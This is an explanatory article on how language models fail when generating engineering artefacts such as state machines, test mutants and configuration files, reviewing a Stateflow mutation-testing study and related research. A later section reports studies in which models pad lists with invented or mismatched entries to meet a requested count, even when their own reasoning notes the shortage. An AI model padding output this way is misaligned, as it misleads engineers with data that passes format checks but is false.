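# How reliably language models follow counts, formats and references when they generate engineering artefacts

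## Engineering artefacts and the ways generated ones fail

An engineering artefact is a technical product with a fixed form that a tool must read, such as a program, a state machine, a test suite or a configuration file. Engineers now ask large language models to write such artefacts, often in sets, such as twenty test cases or five variants of one design. Each unit of a requested set is an item. Generated artefacts fail in three recurring ways: the response contains the wrong number of items, a tool cannot read or translate the text, or the text uses a name that refers to something that does not exist. An artefact with none of these failures can still do the wrong thing, which is a separate problem that is harder to detect.

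### Why a small defect matters

People who read prose correct small errors without noticing, so they can still follow a letter that promises five reasons and gives four. A tool either rejects a faulty artefact or acts on exactly what the text contains, and acting on it can do far more harm than rejecting it.

Two large outages show that a small fault in a file can disrupt a major service, although neither file came from a language model. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions at the network company Cloudflare filled a configuration file with duplicate rows. According to Cloudflare (2025), the software that read the file normally used about 60 entries and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, the software failed, and visitors to many sites behind the network saw error pages for about three hours.

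The security company CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes of July 2024 to a template that defined 21 input fields while the program using it supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no crashes for months because earlier files had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never looked up the missing value. Then a new file required a real comparison there, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed the machines. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that accepts or rejects an artefact by fixed rules, had passed the file because its rules also assumed 21 inputs.

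### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character; for the Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A bracket that opens on line 2 of a file may need a closing bracket on line 40, hundreds of tokens later, and ordinary generation has no separate step that checks whether the two match.

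Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. *How LLMs Work* explains that a low temperature sharpens the probability distribution, a high one flattens it, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. A temperature *T* above zero replaces each probability *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has to name the state that a door enters after closing, and (treating each name as one token) it assigns 90% to "Closed", 7% to "Blocked" and 3% to "Ajar", a state that does not exist. At temperature 1 it picks "Ajar" 3 times in 100, at 0.5 about once in 900, and at 0 never. A low temperature makes output more repeatable but not necessarily correct. If "Ajar" had been the most probable name, temperature 0 would produce it every time.

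Studies usually state the temperature they used, and some compare several. Those comparisons are less useful for the newest models. Claude Fable 5 does not support the setting, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, and OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores it. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash does the same, according to *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, which cites Google's migration guide.

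Engineers have more influence over the prompt, the text that the model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and data. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples of the desired output. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tried three, six and nine examples in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation*. A prompt can also include a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a piece of data must have, with their types and limits.

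### A door controller with five states

An invented controller for an automatic door illustrates the failures. It is simpler than a real one that Valle and colleagues used, which has five states and ten transitions. In both cases, the model receives the controller as JSON. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines JSON as a text format for structured data. Curly brackets enclose an object, which pairs names with values, and square brackets enclose an array, which is an ordered list.

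```json
{
  "inputs": ["person", "position", "obstacle"],
  "states": ["Closed", "Opening", "Open", "Closing", "Blocked"],
  "start": "Closed",
  "transitions": [
    {"from": "Closed",  "to": "Opening", "when": "person == 1"},
    {"from": "Opening", "to": "Open",    "when": "position == 100"},
    {"from": "Open",    "to": "Closing", "when": "person == 0"},
    {"from": "Closing", "to": "Closed",  "when": "position == 0"},
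    {"from": "Closing", "to": "Blocked", "when": "obstacle == 1"},
    {"from": "Blocked", "to": "Opening", "when": "obstacle == 0"}
  ]
}
```

The door is always in exactly one state, and a transition moves it to another when a condition holds. Every name after "from" or "to" is a reference, meaning it stands for something the artefact declares elsewhere, here in the list of states. The names in the conditions likewise refer to entries in the list of inputs.

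An engineer gives this text to a model and asks for five altered versions, each with one small deliberate fault that changes how the door behaves. Engineers use such versions to check whether a test suite detects faults, a method called mutation testing. The model returns four versions, each as a separate JSON text.

| Version | What the model wrote | Can a tool read it? | Do its names resolve? | Does it compile? | Is it what the engineer wanted? |
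|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The door starts to close when a person is present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The bracket that ends the list of transitions is missing | No | – | – | – |
| 3 | A transition leads from "Closing" to "Ajar" | Yes | No | No | – |
| 4 | "obstacle == 1" has become "obstacle != 0" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Nothing | – | – | – | – |

### The order of the checks

A tool must read the artefact before any later check can start. A parser is a program that turns text into a data structure according to the rules of a format. Version 2 breaks those rules, so the parser reports an error and the engineer can't test anything further. This is a format failure, meaning output that the receiving tool cannot parse or compile. Whether an output counts as a format failure always depends on the tool. Under Bray's standard, a JSON parser must accept every text that follows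 the grammar but may also accept texts that do not, so a lenient parser can accept an error that a strict one rejects.

Version 3 parses, but it contains a hallucinated reference, which is a name for something that does not exist where it should. A general schema for door controllers would not catch "Ajar", because it only requires some string after "to". JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* explains that a schema cannot express certain relationships between elements of the data, so a complex format probably needs two phases of validation, one for structure and one, written in ordinary program code, for meaning. An engineer could write a schema that lists this controller's five permitted state names and so rejects "Ajar", but each controller would then need its own schema.

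Commercial tools report these errors separately. Step Functions, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs workflows that engineers write as JSON state machines. AWS's *State machine structure in Amazon States Language for Step Functions workflows* requires the "StartAt" field to match the name of a state exactly, including capitalisation. The service then moves from each state to the one named in its "Next" field. AWS's *ValidateStateMachineDefinitionDiagnostic* lists separate error codes for broken JSON, a schema failure and a "Next" value that matches no known state, but none for a workflow that runs and does the wrong thing. According to AWS's *ValidateStateMachineDefinition*, the overall result is either OK or FAIL, and FAIL means that the engineer cannot create the state machine.

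The next step is compiling, which translates a program or model into executable form and fails if the text breaks the rules of the language. Suppose a version of the door controller contained the condition "person ==" with nothing after the equals signs. The file would still parse as JSON, because the condition is only quoted text at that level, and every name in the condition would resolve. But compiling would fail, because the compiler cannot build a working test from an incomplete comparison. Valle and colleagues found malformed conditions like this in generated models, along with variables that the language model had invented.

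Those invented variables are hallucinated references too, but they surfaced only at the compiler. In the same study, a transition to a missing state stopped an earlier step, the program that rebuilds the model from JSON. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), a study of generated code for machine learning on small devices, describes undeclared sensor constants that surfaced even later, in code that compiled and failed only at deployment or at runtime. The stage at which a defect surfaces therefore doesn't identify the kind of defect, and a study that records only the stage can count invented names as compile errors without distinguishing them from the rest.

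After compiling, the engineer checks the number of versions. Five were due, but a person looking at the response sees four, a program that counts parsed items finds three, and one that counts compiled items finds two. All three figures are count failures. The missing bracket explains part of the shortfall, because it is a format failure in version 2 that also takes one item off the count. If the model had put all four versions into one JSON array, the same missing bracket would have invalidated the whole text, and a strict parser would have returned none. Repeated labels can lower the count without causing an error. Bray warns that when two entries in an object share a name, many parsers report only the last, so two versions labelled "version_2" may arrive as one. The count can also be too high; Valle and colleagues note that a model occasionally returns more items than the prompt requests.

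Published studies do not use these terms consistently. In *LLMs in the Heart of Differential Testing*, Isaku, Laaber and colleagues (2024) had models write three tests for each rule of the Norwegian cancer registry. They used "hallucination" to mean syntactically invalid output, and counted a response as complete only if all three tests were present and readable. GPT-3.5 averaged 97% on that measure. The figure does not separate count failures from format failures or measure invented names, so it cannot be compared with another study's rate of hallucinated references.

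### Valid but wrong

Version 4 passes every formal check but does not contain the fault the engineer asked for. The obstacle sensor reports only 0 or 1, so "not equal to 0" means the same as "equal to 1", and the door behaves exactly as before. The artefact is valid, meaning that it satisfies the rules of its format and language, but not correct, meaning that it does not do what the engineer wanted. Of the five versions requested, only version 1 is both valid and correct.

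Correctness is harder to check because an artefact can be wrong without causing an error message. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, studied models that translate problems from plain language into formal specifications, which another program then solves. When a specification fails to run, the solver returns an error message that points towards a repair. But a specification can parse and run while omitting a constraint or stating the wrong goal, and the solver then returns no such message. Finding these errors takes a source of evidence about what the artefact should do, such as a test, a reference solution or a person who knows the intent.

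The share of failures that come from format rather than content varies greatly with the notation. *OODEval* (2026) tested 29 models on software design diagrams in PlantUML, a text notation for drawing them. Of the failures, 86.23% were readable diagrams with wrong or incomplete content. Another 6.69% were syntax errors, and in the remaining 7.08% the model left out the required markers around its code, so the evaluation could not extract it. Syntax errors were far more common in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), at most 26.6% of attempts were syntactically valid, and 8.6% passed the semantic check under one of the prompting strategies.

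The order of checks also affects how to read such figures. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on Verilog, a language that describes circuits. They put each output through a parser, then static rules (for instance, that two sources may not drive the same wire), and then a testbench, which simulates the circuit and compares its behaviour with the specification. They classed each failed output by the first check it failed. In one example, the model left out the word "end" that closes a block, so the output counted as a syntax failure regardless of the quality of its logic. The models had ten attempts at each of 156 problems, with no tools and no chance to correct their output.

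| Model | Fails at the parser | Fails a static rule | Fails at the testbench | Passes | Passes, as a share of outputs that reached the testbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 90.8% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 81.7% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.3% | 0.1% | 6.2% | 64.4% | 91% |

Gemini 3 Pro has by far the lowest pass rate of these three, and nearly all of the gap comes from code that the parser rejected. Of its outputs that reached the testbench, 91% passed, a higher share than for GPT-5.4, whose code almost always compiled but was more often wrong. Gemini 3 Pro might still pass less than 91% of the time if its syntax were perfect, because the outputs that failed to parse were never tested and may have come disproportionately from the harder problems.

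## A study of generated changes to Stateflow models

The automatic door in the previous section is a simplified version of a task from an experiment by Valle and colleagues at Mondragon University in Spain and the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway. They asked eight language models for deliberately faulty versions of four controllers, then measured how many versions the models returned, how many a program could turn back into a controller, and how many compiled. The outputs contained count failures, format failures and hallucinated references.

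### Stateflow and mutation testing

The four controllers are diagrams in Stateflow, a graphical language from the software company MathWorks. According to MathWorks' *Stateflow Product Description*, engineers can use Stateflow to describe how a model in Simulink, the company's simulation program, reacts to signals, events and time-based conditions. In these diagrams, called charts, boxes represent states and arrows represent transitions. Small circles called junctions split or merge the paths between states.

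*Search-based Automated Program Repair of CPS Controllers Modeled in Simulink-Stateflow* (Arrieta, Valle and Ali, 2024) describes one of these charts, which controls a fridge. While the door is shut and the fridge is cold enough, the chart stays in the state CLOSE_NORM. If the fridge gets too warm, the chart enters CLOSE_HOT and turns on the cooling. When the door opens, the chart enters OPEN, stops the cooling and turns on a light. If the door stays open for 15 seconds, the chart moves to OPEN_15_SEC and sounds an alarm.

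Suppose an engineer uses mutation testing to check the tests for this fridge. The engineer makes deliberately faulty copies of the chart, called mutants. One mutant might set the alarm variable to 1 in CLOSE_NORM, so that the alarm sounds while the door is shut. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them produces a different output on it than on the original chart. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests detect. A test suite that detects 16 of 20 mutants scores 80%, and the four undetected mutants point to behaviour the tests may not cover.

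A survivor can also be an equivalent mutant, which differs from the original in text but not in behaviour. Version 4 of the door controller was one. No test can detect an equivalent mutant, so if 2 of the 20 are equivalent, even a perfect suite scores only 90%. Software can identify some equivalent mutants but never all. As *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) explains, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Duplicate mutants, which behave like one another, take up simulation time without adding information. Simulation is slow, and a single test of the pacemaker chart in the study uses signals that last 300 seconds.

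Conventional tools create mutants with mutation operators, which are fixed rules for changing a program. Arrieta and colleagues defined 15 of them for Stateflow. One swaps ">" for ">=", another changes a delay from seconds to milliseconds, and a third redirects a transition to a randomly chosen state. They built the operators to repair faulty charts, but the same edits can introduce faults into correct ones.

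### From chart to prompt and back

In the experiment by Valle and colleagues, a program converts the Simulink model into JSON that lists the chart's states, transitions and junctions. A second program then inserts the JSON into a prompt template with four parts. The context contains the chart and any worked examples. The input data specifies what to change and how many mutants to produce. The output requirements set the JSON format and forbid changes to attributes such as an element's name or position. The last part is the instruction to generate the specified number of mutants.

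The language model returns several mutants in one response. A program called the mutant parser then tries to rebuild each one as a Simulink model, and Simulink tries to compile the rebuilt models. The pipeline does not report errors to the language model or ask it for missing mutants, so the results describe first attempts.

The researchers compared two strategies. Under the global strategy, the language model sees the whole chart and may change anything in it. Under the local strategy, the pipeline selects one state, transition or junction, and the prompt contains only that element. For a transition, the prompt also lists the IDs of the states and junctions it may connect.

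### How many mutants the study requested

The study covered every combination of its settings, with 25 mutants requested for each:

25 mutants × 4 charts × 2 strategies × 4 numbers of examples (0, 3, 6 or 9) × 6 temperatures (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0) × 8 language models = 38,400

Valle and colleagues requested 38,400 mutants from eight language models, at 1,200 per chart from each model. They describe this as the number generated, but six of the models returned fewer than requested. Applying the published count ratios (items returned divided by items requested) gives a total of roughly 37,000, about 1,400 short of the request.

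All four charts are small. The door, fridge and elevator charts have four or five states each, and the pacemaker chart, the largest, has 11 states and 17 transitions. The door and fridge faults in the earlier repair study came from student projects.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a rule-based program that applies the Stateflow operators at random, and used it to make 200 mutants per chart. Half contained exactly one change. The other half had a 50% chance of a second change and, after that, a 25% chance of a third. If an operator did not fit the chosen state or transition, the program tried another until one did. A program like this makes the requested number of mutants because its loop runs once for each one.

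### Arrival, rebuilding and compilation

Most of the measures come from *An Exploratory Study on Using Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024). Besides the count ratio, the study reports generability, the share of returned mutants that the parser could rebuild as a Simulink model, and compilability, the share that then compiled. It is unclear from the definition whether compilability is a share of the rebuilt mutants or of all returned mutants. Each range in the table runs from the worst of the four charts to the best.

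| Source of the mutants | Released | Count ratio | Generability | Compilability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 87.0–100% | 91.1–97.2% | 74.5–86.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 100% | 94.4–100% | 73.0–89.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 100% | 92.3–97.0% | 76.3–82.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | July 2024 | 93.3–95.8% | 83.6–91.9% | 55.1–70.0% |
| Hermes 3 | August 2024 | 93.3–99.5% | 82.7–92.6% | 55.0–78.8% |
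| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 92.0–96.2% | 92.9–95.7% | 60.3–82.9% |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 89.5–99.5% | 83.8–96.5% | 59.5–78.6% |
| Mistral Small | September 2024 | 94.1–96.6% | 87.8–95.5% | 61.1–78.2% |
| Rule-based program | – | 100% | 100% | 92.0–98.5% |

These language models date from 2023 and 2024. The newest was a year and a half old when the study appeared at a conference in April 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

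Compiling was the main obstacle. Valle and colleagues write that generability and compilability were both typically 0.90 to 0.97, but their results table contradicts this. In the table, generability reached 90% in 26 of the 32 combinations of language model and chart, while compilability ranged from 55% to just under 90%. The table is the better guide because it gives each result separately. The best compilability of any language model, 89.5% for GPT-4o on the elevator, was below the rule-based program's worst, 92% on the door.

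Charts of the same size differed in difficulty. The door and the elevator both have five states, but all eight language models had lower compilability on the door. The rule-based program also did worse on the door, so some of the gap probably comes from the chart itself.

The count ratio is an average over many responses, so very different failures can produce the same ratio. GPT-3.5 returned 97.9% of the requested mutants for the door, leaving about 25 of the 1,200 missing. One response may have been lost completely, or 25 responses may each have been one mutant short. An engineer would handle these cases differently, but the published figures do not distinguish them.

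### The effect of examples and of a narrower task

The worked examples in the prompts were mutants from the rule-based program. Averaged over all language models, charts and temperatures, three examples changed the results as follows.

| Prompt | Generability | Compilability | Duplicates | Equivalent mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, no examples | 93.2% | 80.4% | 45.0% | 37.6% |
| Global, three examples | 96.1% | 80.8% | 25.2% | 10.9% |
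| Local, no examples | 81.8% | 57.2% | 21.8% | 12.1% |
| Local, three examples | 92.5% | 67.2% | 19.5% | 5.1% |

Under the local strategy, examples raised compilability by ten percentage points. Under the global strategy, they barely changed it, but they cut the share of equivalent mutants from more than a third to about a ninth. Compilability alone understates this improvement, because a language model that copies a valid chart unchanged produces a mutant that compiles but is useless. Valle and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had done this in some cases.

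Six or nine examples did not work clearly better than three. Global compilability fell to 78.5% with six and 79.6% with nine, and the share of equivalent mutants rose slightly under both strategies. The researchers suspect that too many examples make the output less varied.

All eight language models had higher compilability under the global strategy than under the local one, by between 7 and 23 percentage points. Valle and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole chart helps a language model keep the chart's structure and variables consistent. GPT-3.5's compilability was 92.9% under the global strategy and 71.2% under the local one, but unchanged copies explain some of this difference, because 60.5% of its global mutants were equivalent to the original. Such copies cannot explain much of the difference for GPT-4o, which scored 90.5% under the global strategy and 74.1% under the local one,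 because at most 3% of its mutants were equivalent under either strategy.

Neither strategy was consistently better at getting models to return the requested number of mutants. Llama 3 returned all of them under the global strategy and 86.4% under the local one, while Gemma 2 returned 90.6% under the global strategy and 99.7% under the local one.

The paper reports in its results section that the local strategy reduced duplicates and equivalent mutants, but describes an increase in its conclusion. Under the local strategy, duplicates fell for four language models and rose for the other four, mostly by a few points. Equivalent mutants fell for six and rose very slightly for two. The researchers recommend the local strategy only for GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Hermes 3, which produced many equivalent mutants without it.

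### The effect of temperature

Lower temperatures gave slightly more reliable output. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the average count ratio fell from 97.5% to 95.2%, generability from 93.5% to 91.6%, and compilability from 73.6% to 70.0%. The share of duplicates fell only from 26.3% to 25.5%, so the extra randomness added almost no variety.

Valle and colleagues conclude that temperature strongly affects mutant generation. That seems too strong for a difference of less than four points across the temperatures they tested. For every language model, switching from the local to the global strategy made a larger difference to the share of mutants that compiled.

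### Four causes of error

The researchers examined some of the mutants that the parser could not rebuild or Simulink could not compile, and identified four causes of failure.

| Cause | Where the mutant failed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The mutant changes a state or transition whose ID is not in the chart | Mutant parser | Hallucinated reference |
| A transition starts or ends at something that does not exist, or has lost its start or end | Mutant parser if the ID is invented, compiler if it is missing | Hallucinated reference or format failure |
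| A condition or action uses a variable that the chart does not declare | Compiler | Hallucinated reference |
| A condition or action is malformed or incomplete | Compiler | Format failure |

Valle and colleagues do not report how often each cause occurred or how many failed mutants they examined. They call invalid IDs the most frequent problem among mutants that the parser could not rebuild, describe invented variables and malformed logic as common, and mention a small number of transitions without a start or end. Low generability therefore points mainly to invented references, but readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the larger loss at the compiler came from invented variables rather than bad syntax.

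Unreadable JSON is not among the four causes. If a response was too malformed for the parser to separate its mutants, those mutants may have been counted as missing.

Some of these errors would be easy to fix in the Stateflow editor. MathWorks' *Manage Symbols in the Stateflow Editor* explains that the editor marks an undefined name with a red icon, infers its variable type and offers to declare it. Declaring it could let a mutant compile, but an invented sensor would still not correspond to anything in the machine. According to MathWorks' *Detect Modeling Errors During Edit Time*, engineers can also choose in the settings whether a dangling transition, one that leads nowhere, causes an error, causes a warning or is ignored.

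### Whether the mutants were more useful

Valle and colleagues argue that the language models were still the better source of mutants, because more of their mutants were worth testing. To check this, an experienced engineer wrote 10 to 16 tests for each chart. The researchers counted mutants as duplicates if the same tests detected them and their outputs matched. They flagged a mutant as potentially equivalent if its outputs matched those of the original chart.

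About a fifth of the mutants were potentially equivalent, too many to inspect by hand, so the researchers checked a sample. They calculated its size with a standard formula, using a 95% confidence level, a 5% margin of error and an expected share of 0.2:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) / 0.05² ≈ 246

The published rates of equivalent mutants average about 13%. The paper does not explain how the researchers used the sample to calculate a separate rate for each language model and chart, so small differences between those rates deserve little weight.

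The results for the strongest and weakest of the three GPT models show how much the argument depends on the choice of language model.

| Chart | Duplicates: rules | Duplicates: GPT-4o | Duplicates: GPT-3.5 | Equivalent: rules | Equivalent: GPT-4o | Equivalent: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 67.0% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
| Elevator | 39.0% | 13.0% | 56.7% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 47.7% |
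| Fridge | 50.0% | 16.5% | 27.8% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Pacemaker | 34.0% | 7.0% | 48.5% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 45.7% |

The claim about duplicates is well supported. The language models had a lower duplicate rate than the rule-based program in 29 of the 32 combinations. However, duplicates become more likely as a set grows. The rule-based set had 200 mutants, and the paper does not state whether the researchers checked the language models' mutants for duplicates within each batch of 25 or across all 1,200 for a chart.

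The claim about equivalent mutants is much weaker. The language models beat the rule-based program in only 12 of the 32 combinations, and only GPT-4o beat it on all four charts.

The researchers also scored how hard each mutant was to detect. A mutant scores higher when few tests detect it and those tests detect few other mutants. Language models outscored the rule-based program in 19 of 32 combinations, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 did so on every chart. The score depends on the particular test suite and does not measure whether a fault resembles mistakes engineers make.

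The language models were also generally faster than the rule-based program, although Llama 3 was slower on the elevator and the fridge. On the door, GPT-3.5 took 0.51 seconds per mutant and the rule-based program took 6.66 seconds, the 13-fold advantage that the researchers highlight. GPT-4o's requests cost €3.99 in total.

The overall argument is convincing for GPT-4o. A mutant that fails to compile does little harm, because Simulink rejects it automatically and the engineer can ask for another. An equivalent mutant can waste an engineer's time because it looks like a gap in the tests, though how much this matters depends on the workflow. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* describes a workflow in which engineers review the generated tests and never see an equivalent mutant, so the waste is mostly computing time. The argument fails for GPT-3.5, because nearly half its mutants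 of the elevator and the pacemaker did not change the behaviour.

### Newer models on a related task

The Mondragon group has since tried newer language models on the opposite problem, removing faults from charts. In *Hype Meets Reality*, Irshad, Valle and colleagues (2026) started from Arrieta and colleagues' repair program. That program spends a fixed time, here one hour, changing a faulty chart and simulating each result, and it saves every version that passes the tests. They replaced 10 of its 15 operators with a language model and ran it on 19 faulty charts. The original program found valid repairs for 16 charts, but only for 4 with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-4.1 mini in place of those operators.

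This does not overturn the earlier result, because repair requires far more precision: it must restore the intended behaviour, while a test mutant can contain almost any fault that changes the behaviour. All three language models failed on a door whose only fault was a value of 1 that should have been −1. The results are also counts of repairs, so they do not update the figures for count ratio, generability or compilability.

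The prompt design is more relevant to those failures. Irshad and colleagues asked for one change at a time, supplied a list of the available variables and told the language model not to invent others. They left changes to a transition's start or end to the rule-based operators. The model therefore cannot return 22 mutants instead of 25 or send a transition to a nonexistent state, but it can still ignore the list of variables.

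One of the pacemaker repairs also suggests that language models can find changes that fixed rules tend to miss. The faulty chart set a variable to 125 instead of the formula the developer had intended, VENT_Sensitivity/5*100. Arrieta and colleagues had calculated that replacing 125 with 70 would have the same effect, and their program had an operator that could make this change. But the same state contained 14 other assignments, and the program never found the right change in five one-hour runs. GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14 valid repairs per run.

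## Producing the number of items requested

An average can hide count failures. Suppose an engineer asks a model for 20 test cases twice and gets 18 the first time and 22 the second. The model has returned 40 items for the 40 requested, a count ratio of 100%, but both responses contain the wrong number.

### Four measures of a count

Let *r* be the number of items requested and *n* the number in the response.

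- An exact match means that *n* equals *r*. Exact-count compliance is the share of responses that match exactly.
- The signed error is *n* − *r*, which is negative when items are missing.
- The absolute error is the same difference without its sign.
- The count ratio is *n* / *r*, calculated from the totals when there are many responses.

The table applies these measures to four invented sets of responses, each to four requests for 20 items.

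| Items returned | Count ratio | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Exact-count compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 18, 22, 18, 22 | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 19, 19, 19, 19 | 95% | −1 | 1 | 0% |
| 20, 20, 20, 16 | 95% | −1 | 1 | 75% |

In the second row, shortages and surpluses cancel out in both the ratio and the signed error. The last two rows differ only in exact-count compliance, which distinguishes a model that is always one item short from one that usually returns the right number. If the engineer has no use for surplus items, it makes sense to cap each response at the number requested before adding up, which lowers the ratio in the second row to 95%.

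Exact-count compliance treats 19 items and 2 items as equally wrong when the prompt asks for 20. *LLMCFG-TGen* (2025), a study of test cases generated from written use cases, avoids this by reporting both the share of use cases with the wrong number of test paths and the size of the deviation. The correct number comes from the use case itself, which has a fixed set of paths to test, and not from a count stated in the prompt.

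### What counts as one item

All of these measures need a rule for where one item ends and the next begins. In structured output, the format usually supplies this rule, for instance one JSON object per mutant. Items are harder to separate in prose, where "The door must stop and reopen when it meets an obstacle" could count as one requirement or two.

People disagree about how to count ambiguous items even with written rules. For *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) needed the true number of items, such as requests in emails or skills in job advertisements, in each of 558 real documents. They wrote rules for ambiguous cases, such as a request that appears twice in different words. Each of them then counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the agreed lists of items. One matched the agreed number on 35 documents and the other on 38.

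Near-duplicates can also make a count misleading. Twenty test cases that all open the same door in slightly different ways meet a request for 20 items, but may be only as useful as one. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a way to quantify this. They run tests on a collection of faulty programs and record a 1 for each test a program fails.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
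|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Program C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Test 4 gives the same results as test 1. Test 5's column is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so it catches nothing that they miss. Only three columns are independent, meaning that none of them can be calculated from the others by scaling and adding. This number, the rank of the table, is an upper limit on the number of tests needed to tell the faulty programs apart. Fewer may be enough, because tests 1 and 2 already give each program a different pattern of results, although they do not catch program C.

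The rank depends on the faulty programs in the collection, so a test that looks redundant may be the only one that catches a fault nobody has recorded. Luo and colleagues could draw on more than two million programming contest submissions. An engineer with a new controller has no such archive, although mutants could take its place.

It is therefore safer to report both the number of items returned, which shows whether the model followed the instruction, and the number of distinct items, which shows how much the engineer gained.

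### When there are not enough items to find

Sometimes no correct answer has the requested number of items. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a hazard-analysis tool whose prompt has a blank for the number of unsafe control actions to generate. An unsafe control action is a command that causes a hazard when a system gives it or fails to give it. Suppose an engineer asks a similar tool for 50 distinct hazards of a device that has only 20. A model could list the 20 and stop, or it could reach 50 by splitting hazards, repeating them or making them up. Scoring by exact count would rate the padded list above the correct one.

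Language models tend to pad lists. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports that when models ran out of facts, smaller ones repeated items and larger ones invented new ones. The models gave answers even when the question had no correct one.

Barali and Paudel measured the effect of the requested number directly. They gave eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) documents containing fewer items than the prompt or schema requested, and counted how often the models returned more items than the document contained. The results below are for requests for three or five items.

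| How the prompt or schema gave the number | Lists longer than the true count |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% |
| "Up to" a number, in words | 42.7% |
| "Exactly" a number, in words | 50.9% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% |
| The same, plus a line allowing fewer items | about 31% |
| Minimum enforced by software that blocks shorter lists | 90.1% |
| The same, with "N/A" allowed as an entry | 51.0% |

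Requiring a minimum number of items lengthened lists only when the document contained too few, and the models filled the remaining slots with entries that did not belong. In one case, the schema required at least three requests from an email that contained one. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Most of the surplus entries were similarly real text of the wrong kind. In a hazard list, the equivalent would be a real component or a normal operation labelled as a hazard, which is harder to spot than an invented part.

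Allowing fewer items removed the effect on average, but the models missed 24.3% of true items, up from 17.0%. Padding became much more common when Barali and Paudel returned short lists with the validation error and asked again. The share of overlong lists rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3, which they ran on a hosted service. Switching on reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of overlong lists, from between 43% and 47% to more than 80%. The reasoning mentioned the shortage in nearly nine out of ten of its padded outputs.

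Barali and Paudel count a short list as correct because it contains only true data, and a padded list as wrong even though it passes every format check. The same rule makes sense for hazards. A model that can support only 20 should return those 20 and state that it found no more. In practice, nobody knows the number beforehand, and it changes with how finely the analyst divides the hazards. A benchmark should therefore either request only as many items as its source material can supply or accept a shorter list.

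The figures may not carry over to closed models. Barali and Paudel cite an earlier test in which GPT-5.5 filled a minimum-length list with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials. They never requested more than five items, so a request for 50 hazards is far outside what they tested.

### Java mutants requested by the line

Large shortfalls also occur when there is plenty to find. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked models for mutants of Java methods (named blocks of code) from two collections of real bugs, Defects4J (open-source projects) and ConDefects (programming contests). The prompt requested as many mutants as the code had lines, and methods in Defects4J average 34 lines. Each mutant had to change one line and be returned as a JSON object containing the line before and after the change. The generation rate is the number of mutants that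 the researchers' software could parse, divided by the number requested.

Wang and colleagues compared their own approach, SMART, with LLMut, the approach studied in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024). LLMut sends the whole method to be mutated, with a fixed set of examples. SMART changes both the prompt and the model. These are the results for Defects4J.

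| Model | LLMut: parsed, of 46,873 requested | LLMut: rate | SMART: parsed, of 35,979 requested | SMART: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no fine-tuning) | 6,519 | 13.91% | 17,579 | 48.86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7,623 | 16.26% | 19,971 | 55.51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10,501 | 22.40% | 22,574 | 62.74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23,708 | 50.58% | 23,083 | 64.16% |

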